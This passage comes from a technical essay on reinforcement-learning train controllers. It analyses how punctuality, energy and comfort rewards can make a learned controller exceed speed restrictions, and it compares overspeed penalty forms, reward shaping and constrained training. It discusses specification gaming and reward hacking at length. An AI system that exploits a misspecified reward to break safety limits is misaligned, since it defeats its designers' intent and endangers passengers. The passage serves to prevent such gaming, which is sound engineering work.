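$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,m\,(v_1^2 - v_2^2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 337{,}800 \times (20^2 - 12.5^2) \approx 41\ \text{MJ} \approx 11.4\ \text{kWh}$$

A train that holds 20 m/s avoids this loss but faces more running resistance. If Zhao's resistance coefficients are in newtons per tonne with speed in km/h, overcoming the extra resistance takes about 1.4 kWh. Breaking the limit still saves about 10 kWh of traction energy.

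How much of this saving counts towards the reward depends on how the energy formula treats braking. Zhou and colleagues calculate energy from the size of the acceleration, regardless of direction, so their formula counts the 11.4 kWh twice, once when the train brakes and once when it speeds up again. A formula that covers only traction counts it once. If the formula credits recovered energy and the brakes return 60 per cent of what they absorb, the saving from ignoring the limit falls to about 3.4 kWh after accounting for resistance. It disappears only if the brakes return about 90 per cent.

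*Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) describes the same problem in electric road vehicles. A term that penalizes effort in either direction discourages the braking that recovers energy, whereas a term based on net power rewards it. In that study, the effort term also duplicated an existing penalty on acceleration, which raised the effective weight from 0.15 to 0.45. Energy and comfort terms can overlap in a train's reward too, since both may penalize the same braking.

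Crediting recovered energy would therefore weaken the incentive to ignore a restriction, but Ning and colleagues leave regeneration out because a controller that gets credit for it coasts later and brakes from a higher speed. Such a controller uses more traction energy and relies on braking to recover it.

Comfort adds a smaller incentive to speed. Slowing for the restriction involves four changes of acceleration: into braking, out of it, into traction and out again. If each change of 1.0 m/s² takes one second, Zhou's formula gives a 10-point penalty for each. A controller can avoid the penalty by taking at least 3.4 seconds over each change. Zhao's threshold is 3, presumably in m/s³, so one-second changes would incur no penalty. A comfort term therefore favours speeding only when its threshold is strict enough to penalise ordinary braking.

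Zhou's weights show how the three incentives add up. Suppose each step lasts one second, and the train will arrive exactly on time if it ignores the restriction and 18 seconds late if it obeys. Obeying then loses the train about 1,250 points for the late arrival, 540 for the steps spent running late, 32 for energy (leaving out resistance) and up to 40 for comfort, so the best policy under this reward alone is to speed.

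Discounting reduces the lateness penalty but does not change the result. If the train is due 60 steps later, a discount factor of 0.99 leaves about 55 per cent of the 1,250 points, or roughly 680, which is still far more than the number lost by braking.

Away from restrictions, slower running usually uses less energy, as the Yizhuang Line schedules showed. The better of Zhou's controllers used about 10 per cent less energy on a track with altered gradients than on the original one, which Zhou and colleagues attribute mainly to the train arriving two seconds late. An energy term can therefore seem to guard against speeding in ordinary running and still favour a violation where the limit drops, because a train that obeys the lower limit has to brake and accelerate again.

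### Early arrivals, late trains and temporary restrictions

If the train is running late and needs the 18 seconds, almost any punctuality term favours breaking the speed limit. If it can obey the limit and still be on time, whether punctuality favours speeding depends on how the term is defined.

| Punctuality term | Effect of saving 18 s when obeying means arriving 18 s late | Effect of saving 18 s when obeying means arriving on time |
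|---|---|---|
| Charge for deviation, early or late | Removes the whole charge | Adds a charge for being 18 s early |
| Full bonus for arriving on time or early | Restores the bonus | None |
| Charge for running time | Reduces the charge | Reduces the charge |

Penalising running time encourages a controller to hurry even when the train has time to spare. This probably happened in Liu and Meng's study. Their stated objective is to minimise the difference from the planned time, with an allowed deviation of 3 per cent, or about 18 seconds. But their reward penalises the running time itself and deducts one point for each ordinary step. In their main result, the train arrived 8 seconds early, stopped within 13 cm of the target and used 699 kWh, with a training score of 9.23. With a different learning rate, the train arrived 86 seconds early, overshot by 180 m and used 905 kWh, yet the score was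 9.30. These scores are training averages and may not match the individual runs exactly. Still, a reward that properly penalised early arrival should not have scored the second controller so highly.

*A Data-Driven Iterative Learning Approach for Optimizing the Train Control Strategy* reverses the usual problem by minimising trip time for a fixed amount of energy. Ignoring a speed restriction then saves time directly and leaves more energy for running faster elsewhere, so a method like this needs a firm speed limit more than most.

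The case for a one-sided bonus is that a narrow arrival window is hard to hit by trial and error. If every early arrival counts as a success, the learner finds successful runs sooner, and the energy term should then slow it towards the planned time. This is reasonable on open track, but near a speed restriction the energy term may also favour speeding.

The effect of a target average speed is less predictable. With Zhao's term and steps of equal length, running through the stretch at 12.5 m/s incurs a larger penalty than running at 20 m/s if the target average is above about 15.4 m/s. The term would therefore favour obeying the limit on Zhou's 1,280 m section, where the planned average is 12.7 m/s, but would favour speeding on a longer section with an average of 17 m/s.

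Zhao's term is a form of reward shaping, which guides the learner during the run instead of waiting for the result. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) relies on a 1999 result that adding a shaping reward of the form $\gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ never changes which policy is best. Over a whole run these terms cancel except at the two ends, so the route between them makes no difference. A penalty for deviating from an average speed does not have this form, and it can change which run scores highest.

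Penalising early arrival removes the reward for being early, but the controller can still benefit from speeding through the restriction, because the time saved there lets it run more slowly elsewhere. Suppose the restricted stretch lies within 2,000 m of track where the train could otherwise cruise freely. A train that runs at 20 m/s and slows for the restriction takes 117.8 seconds. A train that holds 17 m/s throughout takes the same time, needs 5.2 kWh less to reach its cruising speed, and avoids losing the 11.4 kWh in braking for the restriction. Its ride is also smoother, but it breaks the limit by 4.5 m/s for the entire 500 m.

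The incentive to speed grows as the timetable tightens, because each second takes more energy to save legally. On a 1,280 m run where the train accelerates and brakes at 1.0 m/s² and cruises in between, cutting one second from a 100-second trip takes about 0.3 kWh of extra kinetic energy, while cutting one second from an 84-second trip takes about 0.9 kWh. Ignoring the restriction saves 18 seconds and uses less energy.

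A late departure has a similar effect. If the train would arrive 18 or more seconds late by obeying the limit, every second it saves in the stretch reduces the penalty. If it would arrive only five seconds late, and the penalty is for deviation from the planned time, only the first five seconds saved reduce it. Zhou's reward also deducts 30 points for every step after the planned arrival time, so finishing sooner improves the total reward however late the train already is.

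Temporary restrictions are probably the hardest case. Planners include permanent restrictions when they calculate running times, but a restriction imposed the same day for track work may not be in the timetable. If it isn't, the train has to make up 18 seconds, six times the punctuality allowance on the Yizhuang Line.

Wang and colleagues avoid choosing a weight between time and energy by giving punctuality strict priority and using energy only to choose between runs with the same arrival time. This would be dangerous if the controller could break the speed limit, because speeding would be the obvious way to recover lost time and no energy saving could outweigh even a second of delay. Before the controller chooses an action, they therefore remove any that would take the train over the limit. At the limit, for example, the controller can hold its speed, coast or brake, but it cannot apply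 full traction.

### The same result without any learning

An engineer who solved the problem exactly, with no learning at all, would also get a speeding train if the limit were missing. Consider a long level track and ignore starting and stopping. At a steady speed, traction only has to balance the resistance $R(v)$. To minimise energy for a fixed trip time, put a price $\lambda$ on each second and choose the speed at every position to minimise

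$$\int_0^X \left[R(v) + \frac{\lambda}{v}\right]dx$$

The first part is the energy used per metre and the second is the price of the time spent on that metre. At the best speed, a small change in $v$ makes no difference to the total, which gives

$$v^2 R'(v) = \lambda$$

Resistance rises ever more steeply with speed, so the left side increases with $v$ and only one speed satisfies the equation, the same at every position. *Optimal driving strategies for a fleet of trains* (2026) similarly finds that when trains share a limited energy supply, a single driving speed determines each train's strategy wherever the energy cap is not active.

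This equation has no term for the restricted stretch. If the timetable requires 17 m/s, the optimal solution is to run through the stretch at 17 m/s. A better optimisation algorithm would only find that solution more accurately.

With the limit restored as a constraint, the train in the best solution slows down for the stretch and runs somewhat faster elsewhere to make up the time. The limit then has its own multiplier, which is zero where the train would stay below the limit anyway and positive where the limit holds it back. The size of the multiplier measures how much the objective would improve if the limit were slightly higher, so a designer can calculate where speeding would improve the objective most before training a controller.

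### Three causes of overspeed

A learned controller may break the speed limit because it has learned that speeding increases its reward, because it is exploring or controlling its speed imprecisely, or because it has no information about the limit. These three causes look alike on a speed recording but need different remedies.

A designer can check whether the training reward favours speeding by scoring two complete runs, one that obeys the limit and one that does not. If the speeding run scores higher, the controller is optimising the reward as written, and more training will probably make it speed more reliably. This is the only one of the three causes that is clearly specification gaming.

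If the run that obeys the limit scores higher and the controller still speeds, it may not have learned to drive well enough. The random noise that makes it explore during training will sometimes push the train over the limit. Coarse controls can also cause speeding after training. Liu and Meng's controller chooses between full traction, steady speed, coasting and full braking once a second. If the example train applied full traction for one second too long, it would gain 1 m/s, or 3.6 km/h.

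However, imprecision and incentive are partly linked, because a reward for saving time teaches the controller to run right at the limit, where even a small error is a violation. Repeating the run without exploration noise shows how much of the overspeed comes from the noise. If the train still drifts slightly above the limit now and then, the likely cause is imprecise control, but imprecision can't plausibly explain a train that runs through the whole stretch at 20 m/s.

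The remaining possibility is that the controller does not observe the speed limit. Zhou's controller receives only position and speed, and Zhao's receives position, speed and running time. On a fixed route that can be enough, because the controller can learn that a certain position calls for a lower speed. But it cannot detect a temporary restriction. The train's position and speed look the same on a day with track work as on any other, so the controller has to respond the same way on both days, and no change to the reward will make it slow only when the restriction applies. Ning and colleagues include the speed limits and gradients in the state, which is the better design for a railway where limits change.

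A simple test is to move the speed restriction in the simulator and see whether the controller brakes in the new place. If it still brakes in the old place, it has memorised the route. If it brakes in neither, the designer also has to check the reward, because the controller may receive the limit as an input but earn no more reward for obeying it.

### Whether a bad trade-off counts as specification gaming

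Some researchers would hesitate to call the speeding train an example of specification gaming, even when speeding increases its reward. On the narrow view, gaming requires a loophole. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of solving the intended task, and *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* attributes to Skalse and colleagues a distinction between reward hacking and ordinary misspecification. The example train does solve its task, since it carries its passengers to the next station on time. The designer penalised lateness too heavily, or did not penalise speeding at all, and anyone who added up the terms could have predicted the result, so this looks more like ordinary misspecification.

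The broad view is based on the outcome, as is the definition from Krakovna and colleagues, so it groups bad trade-offs with loopholes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to rank outcomes as the designer would, which a wrong weight alone can cause. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a classification with three kinds of reward error. In misweighting, the reward has the right terms but gives them the wrong relative importance. Ontological errors come from measuring the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of punctuality. Scope errors come from measuring the right thing in too few places, such as checking the train's speed only at stations.

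The meanings of these terms can vary even within a single paper. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first treats reward hacking and specification gaming as synonyms, then lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking.

A more practical test compares a policy with existing behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out the definition from *Correlated Proxies*, under which a reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true objective than a chosen reference policy. The reward must also correlate with the true objective under the reference policy, which excludes absurd rewards.

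For trains, the natural reference is a competent driver or the existing automatic system, both of which normally keep to the speed limits. A reward for punctuality, energy and comfort may rank their runs quite accurately, because they contain hardly any violations for it to score wrongly. A designer who checks the reward against historical runs could therefore find nothing wrong with it. The fault appears only when a learner drives in ways those records don't cover. If the true objective puts the speed limit first, the controller that maximises this reward does worse than the driver, which meets the definition whether the cause was a missing term or a bad weight.

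The broad view seems right for posted speed limits, because the railway never meant to trade them against punctuality. A controller that breaks a limit to save 18 seconds defeats the designer's purpose, even if the designer could easily have foreseen it. The narrow view is more convincing where the designer did intend a trade-off, as between energy and comfort. If a controller brakes more sharply than passengers like because the comfort weight is low, the designer chose the weight poorly, and it would be odd to call that gaming.

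## Charging a penalty for overspeed: how large and in what form

The simplest way to fix a reward that favours speeding is to subtract points whenever the train exceeds the limit. Other rewards can outweigh this penalty, so a designer has to compare its size with the reward gained by speeding. The designer can do much of this comparison with arithmetic, without a training run.

### The break-even rate

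Suppose each second of lateness costs $w$ points, and the train is late enough that every second counts. A metre at speed $v$ takes $1/v$ seconds, so it costs $w/v$. Now add a penalty of $c$ points per metre for each m/s above the limit. The cost of a metre at or above the limit becomes

$$C(v) = \frac{w}{v} + c\,(v - v_{\text{limit}})$$

An extra m/s saves about $w/v^2$ in time and costs $c$ in penalty. The time saving is largest at the limit and shrinks as the speed rises, so a penalty that outweighs it at the limit also outweighs it at every higher speed. The condition is

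$$c \ge \frac{w}{v_{\text{limit}}^2}$$

For a limit of 12.5 m/s, the minimum penalty is $0.0064w$ per metre for each m/s of excess, where $w$ is the number of points lost per second of lateness. Under Zhou's reward, a late train loses about 100 points per second (70 at arrival and 30 for the extra step, if steps last one second), so the penalty would have to be at least 0.64 points. A train holding 20 m/s through the 500 m stretch would then lose 2,400 points to the penalty and gain 1,500 points by saving 15 seconds.

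If $c$ is too small, the best speed is $\sqrt{w/c}$, which may be only slightly above the limit. At $c = 0.005w$ it is 14.1 m/s. A designer who scored only two runs, at 12.5 m/s and 20 m/s, would find that the slower one scores better and might conclude that the penalty is large enough. Scoring a few speeds in between would show that the best speed is still above the limit.

The required rate also rises steeply as limits get lower. The minimum rate for a 12.5 m/s limit is four times that for a 25 m/s limit, so a single rate for a whole line has to be high enough for its lowest limit. It also has to be high enough for the most delayed train, because $w$ can depend on how late the train is.

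Energy savings raise the break-even rate further. For each extra m/s that the example train keeps through the stretch, it has about 1.2 kWh less kinetic energy to restore afterwards and uses about 0.1 kWh more to overcome resistance. If the objective gives a kilowatt-hour the same weight as a second, the break-even rate rises from $0.0064w$ to about $0.0086w$. The train loses that kinetic energy only once, however long the restriction is, so for a 100 m stretch the addition per metre would be roughly five times as large. Under Zhou's weights, energy counts for so little relative to time that it adds only 1 or 2 per cent to the break-even rate.

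### Late braking and early acceleration

The break-even rate removes the incentive to run steadily above the limit, but the train can still gain at the two ends of the stretch. If it brakes $\delta$ metres late, it covers $\delta$ more metres at 20 m/s and $\delta$ fewer at 12.5 m/s, which saves $0.03\,\delta$ seconds. For a short delay, the penalty grows with the square of $\delta$, because the excess speed and the distance over the limit are both roughly proportional to $\delta$. The train therefore always gains by braking slightly late.

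With $c = 0.0064w$, the best run enters the stretch at 17.2 m/s and takes 70 m to slow to the limit. It saves 2.1 seconds and incurs a penalty equivalent to 1.1 seconds. Raising the penalty rate tenfold lowers the entry speed to about 13.0 m/s.

A better remedy is to measure the excess from the braking curve instead of the posted limit. A train that brakes $\delta$ metres late follows the same curve shifted $\delta$ metres along the track. The area between the two curves is $\delta$ times the drop in speed, so the penalty is $7.5\,c\,\delta$, which is proportional to the time saved. Any rate $c$ above $0.004w$ therefore makes the penalty for late braking larger than the gain from the time saved, and $0.0064w$ already exceeds that threshold.

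Even with the braking curve, the train can gain at the far end of the stretch by accelerating before it has left. Adding a flat penalty for every metre travelled over the limit to the proportional penalty solves this. Each metre of early acceleration saves 0.03 seconds, so the flat penalty has to be at least $0.03w$ per metre.

### Squared, flat and one-off penalties

Designers often choose other forms of penalty. The table compares six, each with size $p$, for a train that runs through the 500 m stretch at a steady speed. The last column shows how large $p$ must be to cancel the value of the time saved inside the stretch.

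| Form of penalty | Total at 20 m/s | Total at 25 m/s | Size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per metre, for each m/s over | $3{,}750\,p$ | $6{,}250\,p$ | $0.0064w$ |
| Per second, for each m/s over | $187.5\,p$ | $250\,p$ | $0.08w$ |
| Per metre, on the square of the excess | $28{,}125\,p$ | $78{,}125\,p$ | No finite value is enough |
| Flat, per metre over the limit | $500\,p$ | $500\,p$ | $0.03w$ at 20 m/s, $0.04w$ at 25 m/s |
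| Flat, per second over the limit | $25\,p$ | $20\,p$ | $0.6w$ at 20 m/s, $w$ at 25 m/s |
| Once per run | $p$ | $p$ | $15w$ at 20 m/s, $20w$ at 25 m/s |

A squared penalty has an intuitive appeal, because it is mild for small errors and severe for large ones. But it is so mild just above the limit that some speeding always pays. Setting the extra time saved equal to the extra penalty gives a best excess of about

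$$v - v_{\text{limit}} \approx \frac{w}{2c\,v_{\text{limit}}^2}$$

With $c = 0.0064w$, that is roughly 0.5 m/s. Doubling $c$ halves the excess, but no finite $c$ removes it. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, states the general rule that a smooth penalty, such as a squared one, typically matches the original constraint exactly only as its weight goes to infinity, while some penalties with a sharp corner at the limit can do so at a finite weight. The proportional penalty has such a corner.

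*Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) divides a road vehicle's excess speed by the limit and uses the square of the result as the penalty at each time step. With this penalty at a weight of $k$ points per second, the example train's best speed in the stretch would be $v_{\text{limit}}\sqrt{1 + w/k}$. At $k = 10w$ the train would run at 13.1 m/s, and keeping it within 0.1 m/s of the limit would require a weight of more than $60w$.

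A designer can compensate by training against a lower limit. With $c = 0.0064w$ per metre and a training limit of 12.0 m/s, the best speed is exactly 12.5 m/s. This works only for the value of $w$ used in the calculation, so a train under more time pressure would still break the real limit.

A flat penalty per second over the limit also gives a speeding train a reason to go faster still. A train at 20 m/s spends 25 seconds in the stretch, and a train at 25 m/s spends only 20, so the faster train incurs a smaller penalty. The controller in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), also for a road vehicle, has a flat penalty for every step above the limit. It partly avoids this problem by giving a reward of up to 3 points for each step within the limit, in proportion to speed. With one-second steps, a vehicle that obeyed the limit would earn 120 points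 over the stretch, and one that broke it would lose those points and incur the penalty. However, the reward per step is highest exactly at the limit, where the slightest increase in speed turns it into a penalty.

If a penalty applies only once per run, speeding again after the first violation adds no further penalty. On a line with three speed restrictions, as in the example, the penalty would have to outweigh the time saved in all three to deter speeding. Even then, a train that accidentally exceeds the limit by 0.1 m/s incurs the full penalty, which then no longer discourages speeding for the rest of the trip.

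A penalty that multiplies the reward removes the need to choose how many points to deduct. In *CaRL* (2025), a road vehicle earns its reward by making progress along a route, and speeding multiplies that reward by a factor that falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. The example train, 27 km/h over the limit, would earn nothing for the stretch. But it would also earn nothing at 8 km/h over, so going any faster adds no further penalty. Losing the reward for 500 m of progress might also be a small penalty for a train whose reward comes mainly from arriving on time.

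### When a violation ends the run

Some simulators stop the run as soon as the controller breaks a speed limit. How severely this penalizes the controller depends on the rewards it would otherwise have received.

*Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) explains the problem for motors, which shut down when they exceed their limits. If every reward is positive, ending the run with no further penalty is enough, because zero is the worst the learner can get. If the rewards are negative and the final penalty is too small, the learner may break a limit to end the run early.

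Train rewards often consist largely of penalties for energy use, lateness and discomfort, so they carry this risk. Under Zhou's reward, the example train loses about 1,790 points for lateness if it obeys the restriction and arrives 18 seconds late. If overspeed ended the run with a 100-point penalty, the train would score higher by breaking the limit at once and never arriving.

When a violation ends the run and the remaining rewards are positive, the controller loses more reward the earlier in the trip it overspeeds. At 3 points per step, it loses 180 points for a violation with 60 steps left, but only 15 with 5 steps left. The penalty would therefore be weakest at the last speed restriction before a station.

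A large enough final penalty fixes both problems. With a discount factor of 0.99, even an endless run at the worst possible reward per step would total only 100 times that reward, so a penalty larger than that total always makes the violation the worse choice. The motor toolbox includes a penalty based on the same kind of estimate. However, ending runs early also means that a controller that keeps failing at the first restriction gets no practice on the rest of the line.

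### One published penalty against its time bonus

In a published metro design for a 1,975 m section of the Yizhuang Line, the arrival bonus is much larger than the penalty for unsafe steps. The design gives a 300-point bonus for arriving on time or early, and its comparison controller loses 1 point for each unsafe step of 30 m. Crossing the example restriction at 20 m/s would take about 17 steps, so the controller would lose about 17 points, without discounting.

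The bonus falls quickly with lateness. A train loses 54 points if it is two seconds late, 214 if it is five seconds late, and nearly all 300 if it is 18 seconds late. A 17-point penalty therefore outweighs the loss from only about 1.1 seconds of lateness. The penalty would have to be about 18 points per unsafe step to match the full bonus.

These sums illustrate the scale and are not a result from the study. Its comparison controller could not have broken the speed restriction, because the simulator blocked any move that exceeded the limit, deducted one point and left the train where it was. A blocked violation gains nothing, so even a 1-point penalty discourages it. Using the same penalty without the block would give the controller a strong incentive to speed.

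The step length matters too. With steps of 10 m instead of 30 m, the same penalty would total 50 points. Measuring the excess in km/h instead of m/s also multiplies a proportional penalty by 3.6. In a simple grid world with holes to avoid, *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) found that when falling counted for less, the penalty weight had to be larger to get similar results. A weight from one train study is therefore of little use in another unless the designer also adjusts for differences in the units, the step length and the weight given to time.

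### Why potential-based shaping cannot stop speeding

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the shaping result described earlier, that adding $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for each move never changes which policy is best. The designer chooses the number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, for every state. The proof is short. Over a run of $n$ steps, the discounted total of these terms is

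$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That number depends on where the run started and not on how the controller drove, so every policy's score shifts by the same amount and their order stays the same. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the paper, notes that nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

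Suppose a designer tries to discourage speeding with a potential of −10 for each m/s above the limit. Without discounting, the example train loses 75 points when it enters the stretch at 20 m/s and gets 75 back when it leaves. With a discount factor of 0.99, it loses 74.25 on entry, gains 0.75 at each step while speeding, and gains 75 on leaving. The discounted total is also zero, so if speeding was the best policy before, it still is.

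Shaping can help the learner find the best policy sooner. Ng and colleagues report substantial reductions in learning time, and Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the best total reward obtainable from each state. For a train, a designer might approximate this with the total reward for a legal run from the present position and speed to the next station. That would be useful once the penalty is large enough to make obeying the limit the best policy, because without shaping the controller would have to discover by trial and error that braking early leads to more reward much later.

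Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial value estimates are raised by the potential. The shaping therefore only improves the learner's starting estimates.

Other kinds of reward shaping can create new loopholes. Klassen describes a 1998 experiment in which a learner controlling a simulated bicycle received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around its starting point. Similarly, a train controller that received a bonus each time it slowed to the limit, but no penalty for exceeding it again, could collect reward by repeatedly speeding up and braking.

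Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. An overspeed penalty must be one of these other rewards, since it is meant to change the best policy. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the proof of the converse relies on an assumption about how states follow one another, and later work weakened that assumption. The notes also credit a 2012 paper with extending the original result to potentials that change over time. A designer could therefore update the potential when a temporary restriction appears, but the restriction would still need a separate penalty.

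### How train studies handle overspeed

Zhao's survey of eleven earlier train studies shows that penalties are the most common protection, though fewer than half of the studies use one.

| Protection against overspeed | Studies |
|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | 4 |
| Forced braking, in one case through a reference system | 2 |
| Limit in the train model but not mentioned in the learning algorithm | 2 |
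| Safety index set to zero | 1 |
| Run treated as infeasible | 1 |
| Simulator reset | 1 |

The table follows each paper's description of its method, which may differ from what the train can do. The third row, for example, includes Ning and colleagues' study even though that study uses the protection curve.

Zhao considers penalties unsuitable for real operation because their effect depends on the weight, and a designer learns that effect only after several simulations. This objection is partly right. Before any simulation, a break-even calculation can rule out weights that are too small, but it cannot show whether the learner will find the best policy. Needing several simulations seems a minor drawback when all the training is simulated. A more serious problem is that the right weight changes with the timetable, the speed limits and the train.

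Shang, Zhou and Fujita (2021), in *Deep reinforcement learning with reference system to handle constraints*, make the more basic criticism that handling constraints through the reward is like using a penalty function that strikes a compromise between several objectives. Their metro controller instead has a reference system that steps in during training when it judges that an action, or the build-up of several actions, will break a constraint. Their point is fair for a speed limit, which the railway does not want to compromise on. But when the penalty is above the break-even rate, the best-scoring policy obeys the limit. The compromise comes from penalties that are too small or have the wrong form, and from learners that don't reach the best policy.

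### Experiments with different weights

No train study seems to have trained the same controller with a range of overspeed penalties, so the evidence comes from road vehicles and robots. Most of it shows the same trade-off.

For road vehicles, *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) tested 50 randomly chosen weightings of penalties for changing lanes and for not keeping to the right. The resulting controllers either drove fast with many violations or drove quite slowly with few. A separate safety constraint was active throughout, so the experiment concerns comfort and lane rules, not speeding or collisions. It is still close to the train problem, because the controllers were rewarded for speed and penalized for breaking rules that slowed them down.

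*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) compared five fixed penalty weights in a highway simulation: 0, 0.001, 1, 5 and 10. A weight of 0.001 gave nearly the same result as no penalty, and large weights gave nearly the same result as a method that allows no violations. A weight of 1 produced high rewards while satisfying the constraint. The useful range was narrow in this case.

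Heavy penalties can also waste energy. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Method for Urban Eco-Driving* (2025) reports that road vehicles often need high penalties to be safe, but that these make them so cautious that they use more energy and impede traffic. Its alternative is a safety layer that maps each action into a safe range before the vehicle carries it out. In simulation, the layer eliminated the collisions that occurred with the baseline controllers and cut energy use by 17.4 per cent compared with the same learning algorithm without it. This suggests that unnecessary caution wasted some of the energy, although the layer may have helped the learner in other ways too.

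Experiments on simulated robots give similar results. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes a car-racing game and a running robot with a speed limit. Penalty weights of 0 and 0.1 often led to violations, and a weight of 10 largely prevented the learner from earning any reward. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) tried weights up to 100 on five movement tasks and found none that worked well for all five. Larger weights usually reduced both violations and performance, but did not guarantee that the robot would meet the constraint.

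*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) rewarded a walking robot for speed and penalized it for power use. With a fixed weight and no cap on the speed reward, getting the robot to walk slowly but steadily was difficult. With a cap at the target speed, the robot usually exceeded the target, and by more when the penalty was smaller. Some of that excess was useful because it made the robot less likely to drop briefly below the target. A train instead needs a margin below the speed limit.

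A larger penalty does not always reduce violations during training. In a control task unrelated to trains, *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) recorded violations 82.8 per cent of the time with no penalty, 78.0 per cent with a weight of 0.01, 67.0 per cent with 0.1 and 74.5 per cent with 1. The increase between 0.1 and 1 may be chance, because results at the largest weight varied by about ten percentage points. No weight tested brought training violations close to zero, although larger penalties did lead to fewer violations in evaluation after training.

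*Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (2020) tested two forms of penalty on a robot arm. One set the reward to zero when the arm broke a limit, and the other reduced the reward gradually once the arm passed 50 per cent of its maximum position or speed. The gradual penalty led to fewer violations, but neither eliminated them, and with both the arm moved considerably more slowly than with a method that built the limits into its actions. A warning zone that starts at half the limit would start far too early for a train, but one that starts 0.5 m/s below the limit would add at most 1.7 seconds to the example train's time in the stretch.

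Fixed penalties can also work, at least when somebody has found the right value for the task. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a four-legged robot had to run fast without rolling or pitching too far, and a properly chosen fixed penalty kept it within those bounds throughout learning.

### Why heavy penalties make a controller slow

A heavy overspeed penalty makes a controller run below the limit because its control is imperfect and it has to leave a margin for its own errors. In theory, a controller with perfect control would run the train exactly at the limit however large the penalty was.

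If the speed varies evenly within 0.5 m/s either side of the controller's target, and the proportional penalty is ten times the break-even rate, the best target is 12.1 m/s and the train loses 1.3 seconds over the stretch. If the speed varies by 2 m/s either side, the best target drops to 11.0 m/s and the loss rises to 5.4 seconds, more than the punctuality allowance in Zhou's study. Making the penalty another ten times larger lowers the target only to 10.6 m/s, for a loss of 7.4 seconds. In this calculation, imprecise control delays the train more than an excessive penalty does.

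Exploration noise makes control worse during training than it will be in service. A controller that learns its margin below the speed limit with this noise present may therefore keep driving too slowly once the noise is gone. Reducing the noise towards the end of training, and then continuing to train, should recover some of the lost time.

The learning process itself can also make the controller more cautious. A stationary train never exceeds a limit, so if early practice runs bring huge penalties, the learner may settle on crawling before it discovers that it can run safely at 12.5 m/s. *CSPO* adds that large weights make training updates more erratic. Large weights can also obscure smaller terms. When the penalty for a violation is thousands of points, a ten-point difference in energy is hard to detect.

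A fixed weight therefore has to be above the worst-case break-even rate but low enough for the controller to learn to drive well. Methods based on Lagrange multipliers don't need a weight chosen in advance. They raise it while the controller breaks the limit more often than allowed and lower it when violations are below the allowed level.

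## Training with the speed limit as a constraint

Instead of choosing a penalty by hand, a designer can state how much overspeed is acceptable and let the training algorithm find the penalty. The standard framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process. It keeps the cost of violations separate from the reward and asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget $d$:

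$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

$J_R$ is the expected total reward, and $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$. For a train, the cost could be the number of seconds spent over the limit in that step. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget.

Discounting usually applies to the cost as well. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one-second steps, a one-second budget would permit about 2.7 seconds of overspeed 100 seconds into the run. The calculations below avoid this by leaving the cost undiscounted.

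### How the algorithm sets the penalty

The most widely used method adds a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which can't be negative, and combines reward and cost into one expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right)$$

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,\left(J_C(\pi_k) - d\right)\right)$$

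The multiplier rises while the expected cost is over budget and falls while it is under, at a rate set by the step size $\eta$. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) recommends changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to respond.

For any fixed $\lambda$, the learner maximises the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The multiplier is therefore a penalty weight found by the algorithm instead of the designer, and the form of the cost matters as much as it does for a penalty set by hand.

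Suppose the example train can either obey the restriction or hold 20 m/s through it, each second of lateness loses 100 points, and the constraint allows one second of overspeed per trip. Speeding saves 17.8 seconds, worth 1,780 points, and adds 25 seconds of overspeed, so speeding scores higher until the multiplier reaches about 71 points per second. With $\eta = 0.5$, each update raises the multiplier by 12 while the train speeds. After six updates the multiplier is 72, and the controller starts to obey the restriction.

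Each update now subtracts half a point from the multiplier, because the train is one second under budget. The multiplier soon drops below 71, the controller speeds again, and the next update adds another 12 points. Training settles into a cycle of 25 updates, with the train obeying the limit in 24 and speeding in one. The average overspeed over the cycle is exactly one second per trip, which meets the budget. But the railway will put only one of those 25 controllers into service, and it could be the one that speeds.

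### What an average budget allows

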